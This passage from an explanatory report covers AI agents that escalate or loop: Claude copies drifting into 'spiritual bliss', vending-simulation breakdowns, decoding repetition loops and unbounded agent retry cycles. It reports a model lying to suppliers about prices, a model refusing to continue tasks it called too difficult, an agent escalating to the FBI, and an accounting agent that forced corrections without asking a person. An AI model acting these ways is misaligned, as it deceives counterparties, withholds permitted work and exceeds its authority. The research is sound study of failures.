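Escalation can also be friendly. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the company tested the model, describes conversations between two copies of the model given only minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". The card's word counts cover 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

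In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, about nine-tenths of all the spirals in the 200 conversations, so the published average of 15 per conversation overstates how many a typical one contained.

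Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning that conversations tend to reach it from many starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The tone is the opposite of Sonnet's letter to the FBI, but some of these conversations ended similarly, with each copy writing only that it was silent.

When the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual material began. Even when automated safety tests gave the model a task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one of these conversations, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with Zen phrases about a gateless gate.

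### How messages escalate

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer describes the drift as "some sort of feedback loop". The likely mechanism starts with a lack of outside information. A person or a tool normally keeps adding material that the model didn't write, but two copies left alone have only each other's messages. If one copy writes that the conversation is profound, the other has nothing to check this against and builds on it as fact. Each copy also tends to match the other's tone, and may go slightly further.

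Exchanges can escalate even when each message adds only a little. Suppose tone could be measured and each message was 5% more intense than the last. Intensity would rise by a factor of 1.05⁷ = 1.4 after seven messages, 4.3 after thirty and about 130 after a hundred. As with the booksellers' prices, escalation depends on whether the factor per message is above 1. The 5% figure is invented. Real messages can't become more intense forever, which may be one reason these exchanges eventually collapse into emoji or silence.

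The best evidence is for tone matching. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests in which another model played different kinds of user, with 30 conversations for each kind. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 apologised normally for a mistake but became increasingly distressed if the user kept criticising them. They also sometimes mirrored a distressed user's emotions. These tests show that the models matched and amplified tone, but not that this caused the drift between two copies.

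A model can escalate even without another speaker's tone to match. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview by repeatedly sending it only "hi". The model remarked on the pattern for about seven turns. It then began some form of entertainment, often a serial story, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". The Vending-Bench prompt was just as repetitive. In both cases, almost everything the model had to build on was its own earlier text. Language models' tendency to repeat themselves, covered in the next section, probably contributed to the escalation.

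The idea that outside information would break the loop is still conjecture. The Gemini run that recovered after rereading an email and the lower rate of drift in conversations with a task are both consistent with it, though those conversations also differed in other ways. One direct test would be to insert unrelated facts into half of a set of conversations between two copies of a model and compare the two halves. Another would be to delete the closure notice from the Sonnet agent's context and check whether the agent still reported a crime. Backlund and Petersson varied the memory, the starting money and the daily fee, but not the agent's earlier messages. Removing the fee didn't help GPT-4o mini, which tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

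### What has changed in newer models

The best current models no longer seem to break down when running a simulated vending business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of business over 3,000 to 6,000 messages and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs found that the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

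Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test. The new version has better tools for notes and reminders and states the scoring rules more clearly, which could have prevented some of the confusion in the Sonnet run. Averages can also hide a single bad run. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer business simulation, points out that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Grok 4.3, also a recent model, averaged only $35, which could reflect a breakdown or just bad purchases.

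Andon Labs now reports more calculating misconduct. In its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lie to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old one had charged the lower prices. Such lies can do more harm than a letter to the FBI, but they aren't a loop.

Conversations between two copies of a model have changed too, though they still tend to become repetitive. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Opus 4.1's conversations ended in the bliss state 32% of the time, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. However, 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's ended with the copies exchanging single emoji.

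Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to finish. In one, a copy of the model promised to let the other copy's next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and said goodbye, but the first replied again with a turtle symbol. Ash, the agent in the Northeastern experiment, also kept replying after saying "I'm done responding". The fixed length of 30 turns may have contributed, since Opus 4 stopped after about seven turns when it could end the conversation.

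The newer models in these tests also stopped amplifying negative emotion and mirroring distressed users. Their conversations were calmer but still went in circles, as one would expect if tone matching drives the escalation and a lack of outside information drives the repetition. But Anthropic changed many things between these models, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation. Models also still give up on tasks. Several Anthropic staff reported that Mythos Preview had declared a task too difficult and refused to continue, even after several exchanges, and the company's monitoring for emotional language had missed these cases.

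Overall, the distress and bliss have faded, but the aimless repetition has persisted in a milder form. The evidence on repetition ends in April 2026, before the release of models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether a real person would have stopped it

One objection to these experiments is that the agents had nobody to help them. Vending-Bench generated replies only from real wholesalers' addresses, so the Sonnet agent's emails to executives and the FBI could not get an answer. In a real business, a colleague might have told it that the goods would arrive that afternoon. The two copies of Claude had no third party to change the subject.

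A reply doesn't always stop the escalation, however. Haiku's wholesaler seems to have answered, since Haiku called the response "deliberately evasive", but the threats still got worse. The person who ran the same simulated business had no more help than the models and didn't have a breakdown, though one person is a very small sample.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius sell snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model and was supposed to impose some discipline. The two discussed business in their own Slack channel. Staff sometimes came in to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". One message celebrated raising revenue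 from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline" in 12 hours and 47 minutes.

These agents had a job, tools and real customers, but the customers were presumably asleep during the nightly conversations. That left the agents in much the same position as the two copies in the laboratory. Anthropic eventually stopped the conversations with firmer instructions, but closing the channel outside working hours would have been more reliable.

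Having people around didn't prevent trouble in the first phase either, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Particle News' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures* reports that on 1 April the agent insisted it could deliver goods in person wearing a blazer, and sent the security team a large number of panicked messages.

The objection does limit what the simulations can show about frequency. A breakdown in one of five simulated runs doesn't mean that one in five real shops would have one, because staff would probably step in eventually. Andon Labs has since moved many of its tests into the real world. It had installed seven physical vending machines by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes agents that run cafes, stores and radio stations. Those businesses could provide a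 realistic rate if the company published how often their agents escalate and how long it takes someone to notice.

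## Why language models repeat themselves

Some of the conversations between two copies of Claude ended with both sending the same emoji back and forth. Part of the cause may be how language models produce text, because a model can also get stuck repeating a sentence when it isn't in a conversation.

### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it reads the context and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The model's output therefore feeds back into its input after every token, which is a much shorter loop than one that runs through a chat room or an inbox.

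Suppose the context ends with "The meeting starts at", and the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.6, "ten" 0.3 and "noon" 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "nine". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, makes the draw more or less random. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 "nine" rises from 0.6 to 0.78, and as T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

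Many programs also use top-p sampling, which ignores the least likely tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities reach a total of 0.9, so it would drop "noon" and choose between the other two.

### Why a repeated sentence is hard to leave

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetitive machine text by showing that low temperatures tend to produce it. In 2022, Jin Xu and colleagues found that each extra copy of a sentence raises the chance that the model will write another. Pipis, Garg and colleagues report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) that the problem eased as models grew and developers improved the examples they used to teach models to follow instructions. They say it returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Those chains are full of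 legitimate backtracking and rechecking, so a loop can start in many places.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) repeated the 2022 measurement on eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Chen and Wang put up to 200 copies of a sentence into the context and measured the probability each model assigned to the next token of another copy. This probability rose steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, it was about 0.9975 for the typical token in the least affected model, and far closer to 1 in the others.

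The probability that a model repeats a sentence in full once more is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the sentence has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the probability of another copy is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the loop would probably end at once. If each token has a probability of 0.9975, the probability of another copy is about 0.95, and the model would write about 20 more copies on average.

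Top-p sampling can remove even that small chance of escape. With p set to 0.9, the loop's next token becomes the only candidate if its probability is 0.9 or more. Once this is true of every token in the sentence, the model can't leave the loop. Half of the ordinary sentences reached this point after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

But a loop can last until the end of a response even when the model could escape it. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 pieces of structured output, such as tables and JSON records. With the recommended settings, 59 looped until they hit the length limit of 3,000 tokens. At the same temperature of 0.6 but without top-p or any similar cut-off, 53 looped to the limit. At a temperature of 1, the count fell to 24.

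How often a model loops also depends on the kind of text it writes. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and none of its prose, while Llama 3.1 8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of its prose. Agents usually write their tool requests in structured formats, so they may be more prone to looping than chatbots that write prose.

Programs can also lower the probability of text that has already appeared, but this penalises useful repetition too. One popular method, DRY, reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because a derivation has to reuse its own expressions. When a user asked for verbatim repetition, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

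### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. A model repeating a 30-token sentence has to write 600 tokens of it before the response counts as looping, so ordinary rechecking isn't counted. Responses that keep rephrasing the same idea aren't counted either.

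All nine models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. But the student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, so this comparison can't separate the effect of poor imitation from that of small size.

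Looping was also much more common on hard problems. The researchers ranked the problems by how often the model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

In one response, the model had to pair twelve letters into six two-letter words and find a probability. It counted the pairings correctly but then kept rederiving that each word is a sorted pair, until it wrote nothing but that statement. The researchers gave QwQ-32B the same text up to the final loop, and it made progress, so the context alone did not force the repetition.

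### When restating is easier than progress

Pipis and colleagues explain mathematically how this can happen. Suppose a model can't tell apart n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In the training text, the writer takes the correct step with probability 1 − p, and with probability p does something easy that fits every situation, such as restating a known fact.

Training rewards the model for matching the frequencies it sees. Since it can't use the situation to predict the action, it does best by giving every action its average frequency. The easy action gets probability p, and each of the n correct steps gets (1 − p)/n.

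With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each correct step has a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, while the easy action still has 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy action every time, even though the correct step was more than twice as common in the training text. If that action leads back to the same situation, the model is in a loop. At p = 0.3, confusion among three situations is enough to cause this, because 0.7/3 is only 0.23.

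The temperature formula shows how far randomness can help in this example:

| Temperature | Easy, repeating action | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

A higher temperature breaks the loop, but mostly by making the model take one of the four wrong actions. Even at an extremely high temperature, the correct action would have a probability of only 1/6, because all six actions would be equally likely. A model that had learned the task properly would assign it a probability of 0.7.

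The researchers trained a small model on a maze where one path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, only one of which reaches the goal. The example walks moved towards the goal 70% of the time and went back to the start 30%. Under greedy decoding, the model often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

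In a second version, the example walks also explored wrong branches. The model then solved 72% of the mazes at a temperature of 1, but its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Similarly, the OpenThinker students, which are real reasoning models, rarely loop at high temperatures but still write longer responses than their teacher.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while working toward an answer. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, reached a contradiction and started over. It then repeated the same error and contradiction several more times.

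To reproduce this, Pipis and colleagues changed the maze so that the example walks chose among the five branches at random. The model should have learned a probability of 0.2 for each branch, and its errors were only around 0.05. These small errors did harm because they persisted from one visit to the next. The model ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept sending it down the same path, and it solved only 44% of the mazes.

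The branch the model ranked second stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% if the errors had been unrelated. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model had no earlier choice to copy, which suggests that copying alone doesn't explain the repetition.

Randomness worked much better here. At the positive temperatures tested, the model solved about 99% of the mazes, and at a temperature of 1 its walks were as short as a perfect learner's. The model had nearly the right probabilities, so a little randomness was enough to make it try other branches. But if the probability of the correct step has dropped from 0.7 to 0.14, changing the temperature cannot restore it.

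Changing the training examples also helped. The greedy loops disappeared when the example walks were slightly biased against revisiting branches. The mazes isolate the two causes, but real chains of thought don't divide into a few clear actions, and Pipis and colleagues say that other factors probably contribute.

### What happens inside a looping model

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a test designed to provoke loops. It has 700 problems of seven kinds, including square roots to many decimal places, long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The responses contained numerical loops, which repeat digits, and statement loops, which repeat sentences.

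The start of a loop shows up in the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The meeting example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an entropy of 1.3 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.998 and another 0.002, entropy is only 0.02 bits. In a model that Duan and colleagues examined closely, entropy fell abruptly towards zero when the loop began.

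The loop then continues partly because of attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. Duan and colleagues found that attention went mainly to the beginning of the context and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent text consists of copies, the model bases its prediction largely on them.

Memory-saving software can make repetition worse. Programs that run language models normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so that the model needn't process those tokens again. When space runs short, some programs keep the results for the tokens that have received the most attention. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that during a loop, this preserves the repeated text and discards the varied material that might have helped the model escape.

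The researchers' remedy is to watch for several signs of repetition at once and, when the signs persist, delete the repeated stretch from the cache. On two small models with prompts designed to cause loops, this cut the share of looping responses from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. Removing the recent copies mostly ended the loops, which is better evidence that the copies sustain a loop than a measurement of attention alone. Timing also mattered, since 79.8% of responses still looped when the researchers pruned the cache continually.

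Exact repetition appears late in a loop. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of a looping response into 200 groups according to the model's internal state. The response began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied. Sentences starting with "But" or "Wait" became frequent at about this time, as the model kept proposing new attempts that made no progress.

Some responses loop without repeating themselves exactly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model that spent thousands of tokens trying to get one television episode's title right. In similar runs, the model kept saying, in different words, that it must be hallucinating and should start over. A detector that counted exact repeats missed them.

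### An early warning and its false alarms

Duan and colleagues used the change in internal state to predict statement loops. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score, xᵢ, which is higher when the model's state resembles a loop. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, then adds up the excess:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal text, and the sum starts at zero. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

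Suppose r is 0.2, the threshold is 1.2, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds the threshold twice in a row. Scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give sums of 0, 0.7, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1. The high score in the second sentence isn't enough to trigger the alarm, which goes off at the sixth sentence after the scores rise steadily.

Across eight models, the method caught 64–76% of loops before the text began to repeat, typically about 40 sentences ahead. It raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses. Without the rule that S must stay high, it caught 72–86% of loops, but false alarms rose to 40–62%.

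False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in this test, where about half the responses looped. If only 50 of 1,000 responses looped, a detector that catches 74% of loops and misfires on 28% of normal responses would catch 37 loops and raise 266 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be right. That might be acceptable if the alarm only prompts the model to try another approach, but not if it ends the task.

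The classifier also needs the model's internal states, which users of closed models can't see. CUSUM works with any score, including the similarity between an agent's successive public posts, but some scores work much worse than others. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the probability of each token was a poor signal, because a model can assign very high probability to text it is repeating. The small compressed models in that study also failed more often by never finishing than by looping.

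### Open and closed models, large and small

Closed models did much better on LoopBench than most open ones. This selection gives the share of responses that looped:

| Reasoning model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
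| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 (closed) | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, since the closed models ran with their providers' default settings and the open ones with settings the researchers chose. The problems were also meant to cause trouble. On the 2025 AIME, none of these three closed models looped.

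Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and model size, but Pipis and colleagues find that larger models in the same family loop less. Under greedy decoding, for instance, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

Separating statement loops from numerical loops explains part of the disagreement. In the Qwen3 family, the total barely changes with model size, but statement loops fall from 10.4% to 4.3% while numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 26.4%. Statement loops also decline with size in the DeepSeek-Qwen family. Larger models therefore seem to repeat sentences less, at least within a family, but they don't reliably repeat digits less. Differences between families are larger still. Qwen3-8B had far fewer statement loops than a DeepSeek-Qwen model four times its size.

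A smaller comparison supports this. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examines only failed AIME responses. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model returned to a line of reasoning it had already rejected in 83% of them, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 52%. With sampling, the figures were 48% and 38%.

Developers still treat repetition as a problem in large models. *Jais 3* (2026) is a set of six open Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, built on an earlier set called K2 Horizon. The K2 Horizon developers gave only their small models a short training stage to reduce repetition, but the Jais team used that kind of stage on all six of its models. The extra training in Arabic may have brought some repetition back, so this doesn't show that large models in general need such a stage.

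### From repeated text to repeated actions

Some runaway loops don't require repetitive text. The WhatsApp agent that answered its own posts would have continued even if each post had been original, because the fault was in the message filter. Text repetition is a more plausible cause when the model itself chooses the same action again, as in a retry loop.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model was given a task, a failed tool request and the error message. With the failure in the context, the same request became more likely rather than less. Its probability among four possible requests rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

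Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that mentioned neither success nor failure. Most of the effect remained, and he attributes 83% of it to the wording of the request rather than to the error message. Telling the model not to repeat the request didn't help, but replacing the request with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. This looks much like text repetition, except that the model repeats a tool request instead of a sentence.

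Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found an apparently opposite effect in *DeLoop*. They gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks that require many tool requests, and stopped it just before it chose its next one. The model repeated its latest request 3.3% of the time when that request was still in the context, and 48.8% of the time when it had been removed.

The two results are consistent because the first request came from a different source in each. Gumaan wrote the failed requests himself, so the models were unlikely to produce them before seeing them. Qwen3-8B had generated its own request, and once the record was gone, it received nearly the same context and generated the same request again. Gumaan also found that exact repeats became 2.6 times as frequent when he deleted a failed attempt and let the model start again. An agent can thus repeat an action because it copies the record or because it has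 lost the record, and only copying resembles a text loop.

Agents often lose records during long tasks because their programs shorten the conversation when it fills the context. Chen and colleagues count a loop when an agent makes an identical request and gets an identical result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the program summarised older steps. Even with summarising, a quarter of the runs repeated a request that remained word for word in the context.

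More capable models also loop. Chen and colleagues ran three Gemini models both with their full history and with summaries of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three with its full history, but it looped 2.9 times as often in runs where the program had to summarise. Those runs were presumably longer and harder, which may explain part of the increase. It failed 48% of the summarised runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't.

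Training models not to loop helps show whether loops cause failure. Chen and colleagues paired each repeated request with the next different action in the same run, and trained the model to prefer the different action. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so looping in that model was mostly a symptom of being stuck. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, so wasted steps may have caused some of the stronger model's failures.

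Repeated posts in a public channel would often not count as a loop under this definition. When an agent posts the same announcement twice, the forum returns a new identifier each time, so the second result differs from the first.

### A puzzle that false reports made easier

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) studied repeated actions with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another. The agent had up to 20 moves to work out which parts blocked which and free one particular part. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a written description of the parts after each move, and the researchers sometimes reversed the reported outcome.

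With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved about two-thirds. Zenkri and Brock suggest that the false reports broke up action loops. If a part is stuck, an accurate report describes the same state as before, so the model is likely to repeat its last action. A false report changes the context, which can vary the model's actions much as a higher temperature varies its text.

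A trial contained an action loop if a sequence of three or more moves appeared in it twice. About 80% of trials contained one when the reports were accurate, and roughly a quarter fewer did when 40% of the reports were false. The share of trials with loops and the success rate had a correlation of −0.69.

The causation behind that correlation could easily run the other way, because a successful trial ends early, while a failed one continues for all 20 moves and has more chances to repeat a sequence. An agent choosing among four parts at random would repeat some three-move sequence in roughly three-quarters of 20-move trials, but in only about a tenth of trials that ended after eight moves. The 80% rate is therefore close to what random choice would produce. Comparing only the first eight moves of every trial would remove most of this bias.

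Zenkri and Brock call the loops a candidate explanation and note that the models they tested are out of date. In tests with a real robot arm and OpenAI's o1, the agent reached 80% success after 11 moves when given camera images and after 15 when given exact descriptions. Each condition had only ten trials, so the difference is suggestive at best.

None of these experiments traces a loop from token probabilities to a public channel. The relay between Ash and Flux would be hard to explain by copying, because their messages varied and their instructions required a reply to each one. Shapira and colleagues cite the research on text repetition as background, but they also cite work in which planted instructions put agents into infinite action loops in more than 80% of attempts. An instruction alone may therefore be enough to cause a loop.

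Researchers could separate these causes by replaying the log of a real loop on an open model. At each step they would measure the probability of the next repeated action, first with the earlier copies in the context and then with short descriptions replacing them. A sharp drop would show that the copies were sustaining the loop. If the probability barely changed, the instructions or the channel would be more likely causes.

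## Agent programs that retry without a limit

An agent can get stuck even if its model never repeats itself. The program around the model controls when the model is called again, and a programmer who writes "keep trying until it works" may forget to say when to give up. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of such programs, defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other steps with no effective limit. The term refers to a flaw in the code, so a program can contain one for years before anything sets it off.

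### A search that only the model can end

Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. When it uses a model from Moonshot AI, the model can search the web before answering. The program works roughly like this:

1. It sends the conversation to the model.
2. If the model asks for a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and goes back to step 1.
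3. If the model writes an answer, the program returns it and stops.

Normally the model would search a few times and then answer. But the program doesn't limit the number of searches or the time they take, so only the model's output can end the cycle.

Every search also lengthens the conversation, which the model rereads each time, so the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of searches. The same would have been true of the relay between Ash and Flux.

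That loop would probably end with an error once the context filled up, but the code has a second path where this wouldn't help. If the model first asks for a tool other than web search, Hou and colleagues point out that the program exits only the inner loop, which goes through the model's requests one by one. The outer loop then calls the model again. Since the program has added nothing to the conversation, the model gets the same input as before and may well make the same request.

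### Limits that miss the repeated path

Most developers build agents with a framework, which is ready-made code that runs the agent's cycle, and the popular frameworks include limits. LangChain, for example, can cap the number of iterations, and its developers warn that turning the cap off may cause an infinite loop. OpenAI's kit raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns.

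Such a limit works only if it covers the path that repeats. Suppose one agent writes a forum post and a second agent reviews it. The writer may take at most ten turns per draft and usually needs eight. Whenever the reviewer rejects a draft, the program restarts the writer with its count at zero. After 100 rejections, the writer has taken about 800 turns without reaching its limit. A cap of three drafts would have held it to at most 30 turns. OpenClaw avoids this problem by limiting agents that answer a message together to 32 turns, counted from the original message.

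Bisheng may contain a similar mismatch. The function with the search loop runs inside a wrapper that, judging by its name, checks some usage limit. But the wrapper surrounds the whole function, and the repeated model calls happen inside that function.

Retry limits can also multiply. If a tool sends a failing request up to five times, the agent calls the tool up to five times, and a scheduler runs the failed job up to five times, the request can go out 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times. Each limit is sensible on its own, and the programmers who set them probably didn't know about the others.

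A turn limit can itself become part of the loop. When an agent exceeds it, the framework raises an error, and the surrounding program may treat this like any other failure and restart the agent. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce a limit where the feedback arises and carry it along the whole path, so that a restart or a handoff to another agent doesn't reset it.

### A scan of 6,549 projects

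Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find these flaws by examining an agent's code without running it. The tool builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others, including links that a framework creates implicitly. It then looks for cycles that contain a costly step or make the agent's history grow, and checks whether a limit covers each one.

The researchers ran the tool on 6,549 public projects, and it found 340 suspicious cycles in 264 of them. A language model, GPT-5.5, discarded the cycles that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six did have a limit, but it was set somewhere the tool hadn't recognised, such as a framework's default setting.

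| Type of flaw | Confirmed | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool requests without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, review and similar feedback | 5 | 4 |

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher. IAL-Scan covers only Python programs built with eight frameworks. It also does not detect loops in which an agent makes no progress but the code looks sound, such as when an agent rewrites the same announcement 200 times under a limit of 500 turns.

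Loops that pass outside the project's code are even harder to detect. In the WhatsApp echo, the agent's reply came back through WhatsApp, and in a reply loop, half of the path runs through someone else's bot. A scan of one project can't show what another company's program will send back, so the method is weakest for agents in public channels.

To find flaws that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues checked what two other AI-based detectors had flagged, and confirmed seven. But they searched only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found something suspicious, not the other 6,285, and one of the detectors ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the 264. IAL-Scan's results also varied between runs, with two repeat runs catching only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed flaws.

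None of this shows what share of agents have actually looped. A project may contain an unlimited retry that no input ever triggers, and an agent with sound code may still loop every week because of the channel it posts in.

### How often agents repeat steps

Records of agents at work give a rough idea of how often agents repeat steps or fail to stop. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) used more than 1,600 records from seven systems to sort the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, the most common type was repeating a completed step, at 15.7%. Another 12.4% were cases in which an agent didn't recognise that it should stop.

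These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3. The 15.7% is the share of failures, not of all runs, in which the agent got stuck.

Newer studies still find repetition, but they disagree about how much it matters. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), repeated steps were the most common failure in every model tested, with 86 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But repeated steps appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An alarm that went off at every repeated step would have interrupted most of that model's successful runs. Some of those repeats were probably useful checks, like rerunning a test after a repair.

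*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) draws on 900 runs and lists loops, malformed tool requests and uneven recovery from errors among the ways agents fail on demanding tasks.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classifies 944 developers' bug reports from 21 projects, all closed by November 2025. The largest category, with 22% of the reports, was trouble with coordinating and running agents, which includes infinite loops and agents that carry on after they should have stopped. The two most common problems there were faulty handoffs, with 62 reports, and steps in the wrong order, with 40. Infinite loops were not among these two, so they can account for at most 40 reports, or about 4% of the total.

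Two of the reports show how the program can be at fault. In one, several agents worked in parallel, but their tasks repeated and the final step that was supposed to combine their results never ran. In the other, the receiving agent ended its part of a conversation, but the program kept going. Rehman and colleagues also found the opposite problem, where a chain of agents stopped after the first one, so developers can't simply make every program quicker to stop.

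### The accounting agent, 2026

Unlimited retries can become expensive within minutes. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers the report.

A global financial company, which remains unnamed, had an agent that reconciled irregularities in its accounts. The agent could read and change the billing databases directly. According to Churchill, the failure went as follows:

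1. The agent came across a corrupted null value, meaning a damaged entry where the data should have been.
2. It called a formatting tool to deal with the record, and the tool failed.
3. Instead of stopping or asking a person, it kept trying to force a correction, and every attempt made more paid calls.
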